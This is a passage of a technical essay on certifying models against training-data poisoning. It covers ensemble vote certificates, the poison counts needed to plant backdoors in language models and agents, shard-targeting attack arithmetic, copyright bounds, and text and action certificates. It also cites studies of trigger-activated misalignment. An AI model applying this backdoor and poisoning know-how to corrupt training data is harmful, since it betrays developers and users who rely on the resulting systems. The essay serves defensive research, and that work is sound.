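Mohgaonkar and colleagues drop this assumption for false labels. Their method, EnsembleCert, first calculates how many labels an attacker would have to falsify in each shard to make its member vote for each possible class. It then finds the smallest total number of false labels that would change the overall result. Suppose five members vote 4 to 1 for "cat" over "dog", so that the standard radius is 1. If switching the four "cat" members to "dog" takes 3, 5, 8 and 20 false labels, an attacker who wants "dog" to win has to switch two of them, which takes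 at least 3 + 5 = 8 false labels. The certificate therefore covers 7. With more than two classes, the attacker could also switch some "cat" voters to a third class, which narrows the lead by one vote instead of two. Finding the combination of switches that needs the fewest false labels is a version of the knapsack problem, which Mohgaonkar and colleagues show can be solved quickly in this case.

The hard part is calculating how much it takes to switch a member. Nobody can do this exactly for ordinary neural networks at a useful scale, so Mohgaonkar and colleagues use extremely wide ones. As a network's layers get wider, training it becomes equivalent to a simpler method that classifies a new image by its similarity to each training image.

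In the simplest version with two classes, each training image adds its similarity to the total if its label supports the predicted class and subtracts it otherwise. The similarities don't depend on the labels, so a false label only reverses the sign of one contribution. Suppose the contributions are 4, 3, 3, 2 and −2, for a total of 10. Reversing the 4 lowers the total to 2, and then reversing one of the 3s lowers it to −4, which changes the prediction. No single false label could change it, because reversing even the largest contribution leaves the total positive.

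For correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, one type of wide network withstood a median of 219 false labels with 10 shards and 173 with 1,000. For correctly classified handwritten digits, the medians were 356 with 12 shards and 82 with 1,200. With very many shards, the new certificate gave the same result as the old one, because a member with about 50 labelled images often does change its vote after a single false label.

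SS-DPA reached 392 with ordinary members and 1,000 shards, so 219 is not a record. The comparison between 10 and 1,000 shards applies to one type of network under strong regularization, which keeps the model from fitting its training labels too closely. With weak regularization, more shards made the ensemble more robust.

Single models did better still. When Mohgaonkar and colleagues trained one wide network on all the CIFAR-10 data, they could certify some test images against up to 1,000 false labels, 2 percent of the total. Under the standard certificate, no ensemble of 1,000 members can be certified against more than 500. In telling ones from sevens, a single model still had a certified accuracy of close to 80 percent at an attack size where the best ensemble of such models, with 10 members, had fallen to zero. Mohgaonkar and colleagues leave open whether partitioning helps or hurts a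 model's robustness.

A rough calculation suggests why it can hurt. In the simplest version, a model's total is the sum of its training images' contributions, so the total for the whole collection is the sum of the totals for the shards. If there are 10 similar shards and each member needs 20 false labels to change, a single model trained on everything would need about 200. Against the ensemble, an attacker can ignore four members and use 120 labels to change the other six, much as a party can win an election with narrow majorities in just over half the districts. The same weakness remains with more shards. With 100, each member would need about 2 false labels, and the attacker would need to change 51 members, using 102 labels. This fits the finding that, for one type of wide network on CIFAR-10, the median hardly depended on the number of shards until there were very many.

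The equivalence is exact only for infinitely wide networks. For real networks it has an error that shrinks slowly as the width grows. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also tried networks of ordinary width, using the parameter intervals from Sosnin and colleagues, but when there are many classes those intervals can become too wide to be useful after a few training steps. Like SS-DPA, the method covers only false labels, so it gives no guarantee against an inserted document.

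### How many documents a backdoor takes

No such calculation exists for language models, only experiments that show how much poison was enough. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch. They trained models of four sizes on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They ran each of these settings with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each combination.

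A backdoor counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text by more than 50. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict. With 250 or 500 documents, the rise exceeded 200 in all models by the end of training.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger, using 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. In each case, the backdoor worked more than 80 percent of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples. The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate (the size of each training step) by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

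Two studies from 2026 extend this to harmful actions by agents, and both needed more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these were nearly half of the data, and it took about 1,000 for most attempts to succeed. Near the threshold, four runs on the same mixture that differed only in their random seeds had success rates between 23 and 99.7 percent.

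The other study is *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the poisoned commit messages. With 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare character string as the trigger, its 4-billion-parameter model produced the harmful command for only 1.4 percent of prompts, in a single training run. With the file-path trigger and 0.1 percent poison, success rose with model size, from 13.1 percent for the smallest model to 92.7 percent for the largest, although all of them trained on the same amount of text. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to one simple backdoor. Souly and colleagues' finding that adding clean data does not protect the model also holds here, at least in the fine-tuning runs.

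### What a fixed count would mean for an ensemble

Whether splitting helps beyond the certificate depends on how the amount of poison needed to change a model grows with its training set. Let $b(s)$ be the number of poisoned examples needed to change a model trained on $s$ examples. A single model trained on all $n$ examples takes $b(n)$. An ensemble of $k$ members that all agree takes about

$$\frac{k}{2}\, b\!\left(\frac{n}{k}\right)$$

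if the attacker can aim at particular shards. If $b$ is proportional to the size of the training set, as in the calculation for wide networks, this equals half of $b(n)$, and splitting makes the attacker's job easier. If $b$ is constant, splitting makes the attack about $k/2$ times as expensive.

Souly and colleagues' results suggest that poisoning a model takes a constant number of documents, regardless of how much data it is trained on. Suppose that number is 250 for each shard, and all 20 members of an ensemble agree on an answer. To make a different answer win outright, an attacker must change 11 members' votes, which takes $11 \times 250 = 2{,}750$ documents. An attacker who can't choose which shards the documents land in has to put about 250 into every shard, or 5,000 in total. If only 250 documents were spread across the shards, they would still reach all 20 members, but each member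 would be trained on only about a dozen. The certificate for the same unanimous vote covers at most 10 documents. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimate, getting 2,750 documents into the training data would take comments on about 2.1 million pages, compared with about 190,000 for the 250 documents needed to poison a single model.

This inference is untested, because nobody has poisoned an ensemble of language models trained on disjoint shards to see whether the count holds. The threshold lies between 100 and 250 documents, so the total might be closer to 1,100. Shards could also be smaller than any of the datasets in the experiments, and a small model might need less poison or, as Hu and colleagues' results suggest, more. The attack needs fewer documents when the members already disagree. If the vote is 12 to 8, changing three members' votes is enough, which takes 750 documents.

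An attacker also needs a backdoor that makes all the changed members give the same output. If they each produce different gibberish, the nine unchanged members could still win the vote.

### Poisoning overfitting

Experiments on images test part of this inference. In their paper on the practical side of these defences, Wang and Feizi trained ensembles of 3 to 16 members on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They reduced the images to 64 by 64 pixels, added a black square to some of the training images, and relabelled those images as a single target class. An attack succeeded on a test image if adding the square made the ensemble choose that class.

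The ensembles resisted attacks far larger than their certificates covered. A certificate for 16 members covers at most 8 examples. With a one-pixel square and 1,281 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 67.36 percent of the time against a single model and 0.35 percent of the time against 16 members.

Wang and Feizi explain this by what they call poisoning overfitting, in which an attack becomes less successful if the training set shrinks and the share of poison stays the same. A random split creates these conditions because each shard has about the same share of poison as the whole collection but fewer poisoned images. A member trained on only a few of them may memorize those images without learning the rule that a black square means the target class. If an attack's success depended only on the share of poison, each member would be as vulnerable as a single model, and voting would not help.

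Their results can also be used to check whether the number of poisoned images per member predicts success. The following table pairs ensembles whose members each received about the same number.

| Size of square | Members | Poisoned images | Poisoned images per member | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 1 | 1,281 | 1,281 | 67.36% |
| 1 × 1 | 3 | 3,843 | 1,281 | 75.04% |
| 1 × 1 | 3 | 1,281 | 427 | 15.45% |
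| 1 × 1 | 9 | 3,843 | 427 | 16.93% |
| 16 × 16 | 1 | 32 | 32 | 70.27% |
| 16 × 16 | 4 | 128 | 32 | 92.21% |
| 16 × 16 | 4 | 32 | 8 | 56.86% |
| 16 × 16 | 16 | 128 | 8 | 83.50% |

For the one-pixel square, the number of poisoned images per member predicts the attack's success well. With 427 poisoned images per member, an ensemble of three and an ensemble of nine gave almost the same result, although the shards in the larger ensemble were a third of the size. The number is a poor predictor for the large square, because eight poisoned images per member were much more effective when the shards were smaller. The poisoned share of each shard therefore mattered too. Wang and Feizi also made the networks narrower as they added members, which may account for some of the difference.

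The large square is easy to learn, and splitting the data did little against it once a moderate number of images were poisoned. With 384 poisoned images, 0.03 percent of the collection, the attack succeeded 98.27 percent of the time against a single model and 97.25 percent of the time against an ensemble of 16 members, even though each member had seen only about 24 of the poisoned images. If some language-model backdoors are as easy to learn, the estimate of 2,750 documents is far too high for them.

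Poison can also make a model worse in general without planting a backdoor. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with different shares of corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the share of corrupted text, with an exponent that varied with model size and training length. Splitting would probably do little to prevent this damage, because a random shard contains the same share of corrupted text as the whole collection, so all the members get worse.

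## Bounding probabilities, text and actions instead of labels

The certificates described so far rely on counting votes for labels, but many systems don't return labels. Scientist AI would return the probability that an action causes harm, and a language model returns a probability for every possible next token. Twenty members will rarely agree exactly on a probability, so they can't simply vote on it. The developer has to combine their outputs another way, and that choice determines how much damage a few changed members can do.

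### Averaging

The obvious choice is the mean. If member $i$ gives an event $E$ the probability $p_i(E)$, the ensemble gives it the probability

$$\bar{p}(E) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i(E).$$

Each $p_i(E)$ lies between 0 and 1, so changing one member moves the sum by at most 1. If $j$ of the $k$ members change, the probability of any event therefore moves by at most $j/k$. With 20 members, one changed member can move it by up to 5 percentage points.

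A change of five percentage points matters little if the probability starts at 60 percent. But if the unchanged ensemble gives a disaster a probability of one in a million, one changed member can raise it to 5 percent, which is 50,000 times as high. If the system only reports the probability, the result is a false alarm. If it samples its output from the averaged distribution, as language models often do, it now has a 5 percent chance of producing the disastrous output.

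Averaging is weaker still if the ensemble mixes its members again at every token. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*, show that drawing a token from the average of several models gives the same distribution as picking one model at random and letting it write the token. They use this to save computation by running only one model at each step. It also means that each of 20 members writes, on average, five tokens of a 100-token text. The chance that a particular member writes none is $0.95^{100}$, about 0.6 percent.

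A single token can do harm. If a changed member writes "Sure" where the others would have written "Sorry", the other members continue from "Sure". The only general bound on the changed member's influence over a whole 100-token text is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4 percentage points, which is almost no protection. A developer can restore the 5-point bound by picking one member at random at the start and letting it write the whole text. But a user who asks 100 questions will then almost certainly get at least one answer from the changed member.

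### The median

The median is the middle value of a sorted list, and a few extreme values can't move it far. If 21 members each estimate the probability that an action causes harm, the median is the 11th smallest estimate. Suppose the 8th to 14th smallest are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1 percent, so the median is 0.7 percent. If three members' estimates change, the new median still lies between 0.4 and 1.1 percent, the values three places below and above the old one.

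The upper limit holds because at least 11 of the 14 smallest estimates don't change. At least 11 of the 21 new estimates are therefore no higher than 1.1 percent, so the median can't be higher either. The same argument applied to the 14 largest estimates gives the lower limit. In general, if $j$ members change, the new median stays within $j$ places of the old one in the original sorted list.

Hammoudeh and Lowd use this to certify regression, the prediction of numbers instead of labels. They fix a threshold $\xi$ and count the members whose predictions are at or below it. If $T$ members, an odd number, make predictions and $m$ of these are at most $\xi$, the median stays at or below $\xi$ under any

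$$R = m - \left\lceil \frac{T}{2} \right\rceil$$

insertions or deletions in the training data. Suppose a guardrail blocks an action if the median exceeds 1 percent. In the example, 13 members are at or below 1 percent, so the decision to allow the action is certified against 13 − 11 = 2 changes. Choosing a threshold turns the problem back into a vote between "at most 1 percent" and "more than 1 percent", which is why Hammoudeh and Lowd could reuse the certificates for labels. In their best results, they guaranteed the accuracy of half the test predictions against changes to 1 percent of the training data, and of 30 percent of the predictions against changes to 4 percent.

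The bound is only useful if the members' estimates are close together. If 11 members estimate the risk at zero and 10 estimate it at 90 percent, the median is zero, but changing one member can move it to 90 percent. The median also changes little when only a minority of members is right, such as when just 5 of the 21 shards contain the documents that reveal a danger. The warnings of those five members would at least raise an average.

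Medians are also a problem when there are several exclusive outcomes, because the medians of their probabilities need not sum to one. Suppose three members give three outcomes the probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0), (0, 0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0, 0.6). The median for each outcome is 0.4, so the medians sum to 1.2. If each member is instead certain of a different outcome, all three medians are zero and cannot be rescaled to sum to one. When rescaling is possible, it weakens the bound, because a change in one outcome's median then alters the probabilities of the others. The median is therefore suited to yes-or-no questions such as "does this cause harm?", but not to choosing among 50,000 possible next tokens.

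### The minimum of two models

For rare events, a bound that multiplies the original probability by a small factor is much better than one that adds 5 percentage points to it. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) shows how to get a multiplicative bound by training models on disjoint data. Vyas, Kakade and Barak wanted to stop a model from reproducing a copyrighted work in its training data, but their argument works for any training item.

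They split the data into two halves and train one model on each. Call the models' output distributions for a given prompt $q_1$ and $q_2$. The combined model gives each output the smaller of its two probabilities and then rescales the results to sum to one:

$$p(y) = \frac{\min\{q_1(y),\, q_2(y)\}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \min\{q_1(y),\, q_2(y)\}.$$

The size of $Z$ depends on how much the two models disagree. The usual measure of this is the total variation distance,

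$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |q_1(y) - q_2(y)|,$$

which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no output in common. The smaller of two numbers equals half their sum minus half the difference between them. Summed over all outputs, this gives $Z = 1 - \mathrm{TV}$.

Now suppose a novel is in the first half of the data and nowhere in the second. The second model has never seen it. For every output, $p(y)$ is at most $q_2(y)/Z$, because the minimum is never larger than $q_2(y)$. Adding this up over all the outputs that make up an event $E$, such as "the text copies a page of the novel", gives

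$$p(E) \;\leq\; \frac{q_2(E)}{1-\mathrm{TV}}.$$

So the event is at most $1/(1-\mathrm{TV})$ times as likely as under the model that never saw the novel. If the novel is in the second half, the same bound holds with $q_1$.

If $\mathrm{TV} = 0.5$, the combined model is at most twice as likely to copy the page as a model that has never seen it. Vyas and colleagues give an extreme example in which each model has memorized one work from its own half of the data and recites it half of the time. The two models otherwise behave identically. Averaging them would produce a memorized work in half of all outputs. Taking the minimum removes both works, because each has probability zero under one of the models. All other outputs become exactly twice as likely, so the factor of two can't be improved.

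The guarantee covers an item that appears in only one half. If an item may appear in up to $m$ training examples, Vyas and colleagues split the data into $m+1$ shards and take the minimum over all the models. At least one shard doesn't contain the item, so at least one model limits its probability. A vote needs most models to be unaffected, but the minimum needs only one, so it is stronger in that respect. However, many distributions overlap less than two do, which makes $Z$ smaller and the bound weaker. Covering 250 poisoned documents this way would take 251 models.

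The bound limits how much a training item can raise the probability of an output, but not how much it can lower it, because any member can suppress an output by giving it a probability of zero. Suppose the first model puts the probability of harm at 0 and the second puts it at 90 percent. The minimum is 0 for "harm" and 10 percent for "no harm", so after rescaling, the combined model gives "no harm" a probability of 100 percent. This is ten times the second model's probability, which is the largest increase the inequality allows when the total variation distance is 0.9. The rule therefore suits a system that writes text, where the main concern is an output that should never appear, better than one that warns of danger.

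### Why the bound fades for long texts

Vyas and colleagues apply the minimum to one token at a time, because nobody can list all possible texts. The factors for each token then multiply, so if TV is 0.5 at every token, the bound allows a text of ten tokens to be up to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as likely as under the unexposed model. After 100 tokens, the factor exceeds $10^{30}$. Applying the minimum to whole texts would not solve the problem, because small differences at each token add up until the two models' distributions over long texts hardly overlap.

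Real models agree more than this. Vyas and colleagues trained two language models with 350 million parameters on separate parts of a web collection and found an average bound of 0.228 bits per token, or a factor of about 1.17. For two models with 125 million parameters, the average was 0.508 bits, or a factor of 1.42. The combined models also predicted text slightly better than their component models. If the bound stays at 0.228 bits per token, the factor for 100 tokens from the larger combined model is $2^{22.8}$, or about 7 million.

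Whether this is acceptable depends on the event. The larger models' uncertainty about the next token was 3.225 bits on average, so a particular 100-token passage has a probability of roughly $2^{-322}$ under a model that has never seen it. Multiplying this by 7 million still gives about one in $10^{90}$, so the protection against word-for-word copying remains excellent. But the event "the text contains dangerous advice" covers many different texts. If the unexposed model writes such a text once in a million times, the bound passes 100 percent after about 88 tokens, so it no longer guarantees anything.

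For images, Vyas and colleagues tested a variant that starts from a model trained on all the data. It draws an image from this full model and discards it if the full model's probability for it is more than $2^k$ times as high as that of either of the two models trained on half the data. They added many copies of two extra photographs to CIFAR-10, about 2 percent of the training set in total, and put each photograph in a different half. The full model often reproduced them. With $k = 500$, the filtered model reproduced neither in 2,000 samples, while discarding only 3.5 percent of the images drawn. The bound still rules out exact copies with a factor as large as $2^{500}$, because they estimate that a typical CIFAR-10 image has a probability of only about $2^{-7680}$ under a good model.

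### Special prompts and repeated questions

In the main later criticism, *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2025) proves that models can satisfy the definition of Vyas and colleagues and still copy their training data word for word.

One of Cohen's constructions uses a prompt that depends on the training data. The training procedure stores each book under a summary of its ideas and returns the book whenever a prompt matches the summary. Given such a prompt, the model trained on the half of the data containing the book returns it with probability 1, while the other model gives this exact text some tiny probability, say $10^{-300}$. The minimum of the two is zero for every text except the book, so rescaling raises the book's probability from $10^{-300}$ to 1. The combined model then recites the book every time, although the user supplied only its ideas. This doesn't contradict the inequality,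 because TV is almost exactly 1 and so the bound is meaningless.

The failure comes from the rescaling step, which forces the combined model to answer no matter how little the two models have in common. Cohen notes that in such a case the variant that discards images would sometimes never finish. This is safer than forcing an answer. Consensus sampling, a related rule, is designed to abstain when the members disagree too much.

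Cohen's other construction exploits the fact that the guarantee covers each prompt separately. If each answer can reveal a small fraction of a bit about the training data, a user who asks enough questions can combine what the answers reveal. Cohen shows that, however strict the limit per answer, some models satisfy it and still let a user reconstruct the entire training set with probability above 99 percent. Both constructions rely on training procedures that Cohen designed for the purpose, and Cohen accepts that the method may give useful protection in many ordinary settings.

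As a replacement, Cohen compares everything a user produces, after any number of prompts, with what the same user would have produced using a model trained without the work. Differential privacy satisfies this stricter definition if material from each copyrighted work appears in at most one training item. However, the bound grows in proportion to the number of copyrighted works in the data, and Cohen considers the result mostly theoretical.

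### Voting on text

The members of a language-model ensemble can also vote on each token. Each predicts the next token, the ensemble outputs the token with the most votes, and all members continue from the same text. Mihnea Ghitu and Matthew Wicker work out what this guarantees in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*.

The usual certificate applies directly to the first token. It applies to a later token only if all the earlier tokens are unchanged, because the members choose each token based on the ones before it. The certificates can still be chained to cover a whole passage, whose certified radius is the smallest radius of any token in it. For example, if each of the first ten tokens has a certified radius of at least 5, an attack of size 5 can't change the first token. The members then choose the second token given the same preceding text, so the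 attack can't change that one either, and the same reasoning applies to the rest of the ten.

Ghitu and Wicker call this property stability, meaning that the attack can't change any token. Stability is the right requirement for a laboratory instruction, where changing "2.3 g" to "2.2 g" could spoil the experiment, but it is too strict for ordinary advice. If the ensemble would have written "You should clean the surface with bleach and water", starting the answer with "To" instead of "You" does no harm. Ordinary advice only needs what they call validity, which means that the attack can't produce a particular harmful output, such as a recommendation to mix bleach with ammonia.

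Validity is often much easier to guarantee than stability. Suppose 20 members have written "Mix the bleach with", and their votes for the next word are 9 for "water", 8 for "vinegar", 3 for "soap" and none for "ammonia". One changed vote can turn "water" into "vinegar", so the stability radius is 0. To get "ammonia", an attacker must overtake both leading words. With six changed votes, "ammonia" has 6, but "water" and "vinegar" still have at least 11 between them, so one of them has at least 6. If "ammonia" loses ties, the attack fails. With seven changed votes, "ammonia" can have 7 while "water" and "vinegar" have 5 each, so the validity radius is 6. Comparing "ammonia" only with "water" would have given a radius of 4.

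Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, works out the cheapest such attack. It takes votes from the leading token until that token is level with the second, then from both until they are level with the third, and gives every vote to the target until the target wins. The result can also be written as a condition. Let $n_y$ be the votes for token $y$ and $t$ the target. An attacker who changes $c$ votes can make $t$ win if and only if

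$$\sum_{y \neq t} \max\{\,n_y - n_t - c + \mathbb{1}[y < t],\; 0\,\} \;\leq\; c.$$

The left side counts the votes that the attacker must take from rivals that would otherwise still beat the target, and the attacker can make only $c$ changes. As before, the term $\mathbb{1}[y<t]$ is 1 if the rival wins ties. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, had already derived this condition for votes on actions.

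Ghitu and Wicker print a slightly different formula for the radius. It gives the number of votes the target ends up with instead of the number that had to change. The two are equal only if the target starts with no votes. Otherwise, the printed formula's radius is too large.

### Phrases and conversations

Voting after every token is slow, so the members can instead write several tokens on their own and vote on the whole phrase. The same certificates apply, with phrases in place of tokens. But members who agree in substance may choose different words and split the vote. In an experiment with five-token phrases, Ghitu and Wicker found certificates about as strong as those for single tokens at the start of an answer and stronger ones later on. This was because the members tended to give the same stock refusal, which is not entirely encouraging.

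To rule out a harmful sentence, Ghitu and Wicker again take the smallest radius of any of its tokens. This is very cautious, because an attacker who wants the whole sentence has to force every token, so the attack must be at least large enough to force the hardest one. More seriously, the certificate covers only the wording that the developer specified, so ruling out "mix bleach with ammonia" doesn't rule out "combine ammonia and bleach".

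For conversations, Ghitu and Wicker assume that an attack succeeds only if the harmful behaviour continues over several turns. The attacker has to choose one set of poisoned examples for all the turns, but changing each answer may require changing different members of the ensemble. An optimization program searches for the most effective attack across all the prompts. The resulting certificate limits the share of answers that any single attack can change, but it doesn't protect a particular answer.

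### How much text the certificates cover

The strongest results are for tool calling, in which a language model chooses an external program to run. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples involving 150 tools into 500 shards of 100 examples. They fine-tuned a copy of the same 1-billion-parameter model on each shard and treated every other valid tool call as a harmful target. The median certified radius was 249, about 0.5 percent of the training examples. This is practically the maximum for an ensemble of 500 models, so the vote must have been almost unanimous for at least half of the test prompts. When they fine-tuned only the last three layers to save time, the median fell to 163.

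Tool calling is a favourable case because the list of possible answers is short and known in advance. The members also share a base model, which makes them more likely to agree.

Free text is much harder. Ghitu and Wicker split a collection of human preferences into 20 shards. Each example pairs two answers to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. Ghitu and Wicker tuned 20 copies of a language model, one on each shard, to favour the preferred answers, and repeated this with three different models. The following table shows the average number of tokens certified from the start of an answer, with a column for each number of inserted or deleted preference examples. For validity, the targets were helpful but potentially unsafe answers from the collection.

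| Guarantee | Model | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability, plain vote | OLMo, 1 billion parameters | 6.14 | 2.82 | 1.44 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| | Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.75 | 2.55 | 1.26 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| | Qwen 1.5, 4 billion | 6.30 | 3.46 | 2.08 | 1.22 | 0.45 |
| Stability, run-off | OLMo | 8.09 | 6.55 | 3.65 | 1.89 | 0.80 |
| | Gemma 2 | 8.31 | 5.92 | 3.18 | 1.74 | 0.78 |
| | Qwen 1.5 | 7.96 | 7.67 | 4.52 | 2.68 | 1.30 |
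| Validity | OLMo | 20.78 | 19.67 | 19.34 | 14.69 | 9.21 |
| | Gemma 2 | 20.49 | 19.09 | 18.45 | 13.12 | 8.19 |
| | Qwen 1.5 | 25.43 | 23.87 | 21.84 | 14.72 | 8.56 |

With a plain vote, the stability guarantee covers only about six tokens of an answer that may run to a hundred if a single training example is changed. Against nine changes, it covers at most half a token on average, so it usually fails at the first token. The run-off election described earlier helps considerably but still certifies only about one token against nine changes. The guarantee for a passage depends on its closest vote, and ordinary prose soon reaches a point where two continuations are equally good.

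The validity guarantee holds against many more changes. With five changes, an attacker could not force the first token of the unsafe answer for 95.6 to 99.1 percent of the prompts, depending on the model. With nine, the figure dropped to between 26 and 55 percent. If Ghitu and Wicker used the formula as printed, these percentages are somewhat too high wherever the harmful token already had votes. Real attacks on such ensembles may achieve much less than the certificates allow.

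Ghitu and Wicker also calculated the certificate for conversations, using batches of 100 separate prompts. They report that an attacker making nine changes could not force the first harmful token for 92.6 to 99 percent of the prompts. For Gemma 2, the figure rose from 26 to 95.5 percent, while the corresponding stability certificate never gained more than about 9 points. The validity figures are open to doubt because the optimization problem, as printed, lets the attacker change only members that already vote for the harmful token, which is the reverse of what the proof describes. If the code contains the same mistake, the true figures are much lower.

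### Voting on actions

An agent's action changes the situation in which it makes its next decision, so a certificate for one action guarantees little about where the agent ends up. Wu and colleagues developed COPA to deal with this problem.

COPA applies to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act from recorded experience instead of by trial and error. Each record, called a trajectory, lists the situations an earlier agent encountered, the actions it took and the rewards it received. Training on these records produces a policy, a rule that chooses an action in each situation to collect as much reward as possible. Wu and colleagues hash whole trajectories into shards, train one policy on each shard and let the policies vote on every action.

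For a single action, the certificate is the same as for a label. It can guarantee, for example, that a car will still brake for a particular pedestrian even if an attacker has tampered with up to ten trajectories. To certify the total reward, Wu and colleagues search through everything that could happen under an attack of a given size.

Suppose 50 policies steer a delivery robot. At a junction, 35 vote to turn left and 15 to turn right. The left turn leads to the customer and a total reward of 10, and the votes on that route are nearly unanimous. On the right-hand route the robot comes to a canal, where 28 policies vote to stop and 22 to drive on. Stopping gives a total reward of 2 and driving on gives −20. An attack on nine trajectories can't change the turn at the junction, so the robot is certain to collect 10. An attack on twelve can send the robot right, to the canal, where four changed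 votes are enough to make it drive on. The certified reward for an attack on twelve trajectories is therefore −20.

COPA carries out this search systematically, starting with no attack and raising the attack size to the next number at which some action can change. It uses the same condition as for harmful tokens to find the actions an attacker could force in each situation. It then follows every new route to its end and records the lowest total reward. This works only if each action always has the same result, since otherwise there is no definite route to follow. The number of routes can also grow exponentially with the number of steps.

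Wu and colleagues noticed that a few decisions are often much easier to attack than the rest, such as the one made just before the ball reaches the paddle in the video game Pong. One remedy is to add up the votes from several successive moments, which helps if the right action usually stays the same for a while. In experiments with 50 shards, this improved the certificates in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road. Voting separately at each moment was often better in Breakout and in a simulation of highway driving, where good actions change more quickly.

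### Successors to COPA

Voting doesn't work for a steering angle chosen from a continuous range, because the policies would almost never choose exactly the same one. The median would work for a single angle, but COPA's search needs a short list of possible actions, which the median doesn't provide. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses differential privacy instead of shards, adding noise during training. Its guarantees cover continuous actions and environments in which the same action can have different results.

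They bound the expected total reward, averaged over the randomness in both training and the environment. If $J$ is the expected reward after training on clean data and $\tilde{J}$ the expected reward after an attack, then

$$\tilde{J} \;\geq\; e^{-\epsilon}\,(J - b\,\delta),$$

where $b$ is the highest possible total reward, and $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ describe how strongly the trained policy can depend on the records that the attacker controls. Less noise or a larger attack makes them bigger. If $\delta$ is negligible, $\epsilon = 0.1$ guarantees about 90 percent of the original reward and $\epsilon = 0.69$ about half.

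Liu and colleagues report that their method guarantees at least half of the original performance with up to 7 percent of the training data poisoned, compared with 0.008 percent for COPA. Part of this gap arises because a vote among fifty policies can withstand at most about 25 changed trajectories, however many there are in total, so the percentage shrinks as the data grow. COPA's bound also holds with certainty for one specific run, whereas the newer bound applies to an average and has a small chance of being wrong because it is estimated from a sample of trained policies.

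Average reward is also a poor measure of safety when rare disasters matter most. A car that crashes on five trips out of 100 may keep 95 percent of its expected reward, unless the reward for a crash is extremely low. Liu and colleagues therefore also certify individual actions, so a developer can check the decisions where a mistake would be catastrophic.

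## Objectives that come from particular training data

An objective is a pattern across many outputs, so a certificate for one particular output does not cover it. To find out whether splitting the data limits an objective, we need a way to tell when a model has one and which part of the data caused it.

### A definition by comparison

Suppose a shopping assistant's training data include a phone maker's web pages, and the assistant comes to favour that maker's phones. To measure this, a developer can collect a set $X$ of test inputs, such as requests for gift ideas. A judge, either a person or another model, then gives each answer a score $J$ from 0 to 1 for how strongly it promotes the phones. The model's rate is the average score:

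$$R(f) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} J(x, f(x)).$$

The developer also picks a threshold $\tau$, above which the model counts as having the objective. A subset $S$ of the training data $D$ induces the objective if

$$R(f_D) \geq \tau \quad \text{and} \quad R(f_{D \setminus S}) < \tau.$$

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) measures the effects of fine-tuning in nearly this way. Its threshold is the top of the 95 percent confidence interval for the model's rate before fine-tuning. Its $S$ is the whole fine-tuning set, so "without $S$" means the original model.

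A single bad recommendation is not an objective, because it may be an accident of one input. A factual error is not an objective either, even if it affects many inputs. If the web pages overstate the phone's battery life, the assistant may repeat the false figure whenever someone asks about batteries. But it would still recommend a rival phone with a better camera to a customer who cares only about the camera. An assistant with the objective of favoring the phone would play down the rival's camera too.

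A backdoor may or may not involve an objective. Souly and colleagues' trigger produced gibberish, which serves no objective. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes models with a broad disposition to behave badly, on all sorts of subjects, that appears only when the user's message contains a trigger.

### Why the inputs and the training procedure matter

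The same model can give harmful answers on one set of inputs and none on another. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model never gave a harmful answer when a user wrote that they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were harmful when the user was bored on a fishing trip. So the poisonous recipes induced a harmful disposition if $X$ includes questions about the sea, but apparently not if it doesn't.

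The training procedure has to be held fixed because the same data can have different effects under different procedures. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's layers, with a version that updates only the last three. Updating only the last three could teach the model its narrow task without unsafe behaviour spreading to other subjects. With ordinary fine-tuning, changing the usual settings generally couldn't limit the spread without also making the model learn the task less well.

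The procedure also includes the base model and, as in any measurement of influence, the random seed. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) try to remove unwanted behaviour by combining models trained on different sources. They define a source as teaching a behaviour if, given a chosen fine-tuning procedure and a fixed distribution of test inputs, it raises the behaviour's rate above the base model's.

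### Emergent misalignment

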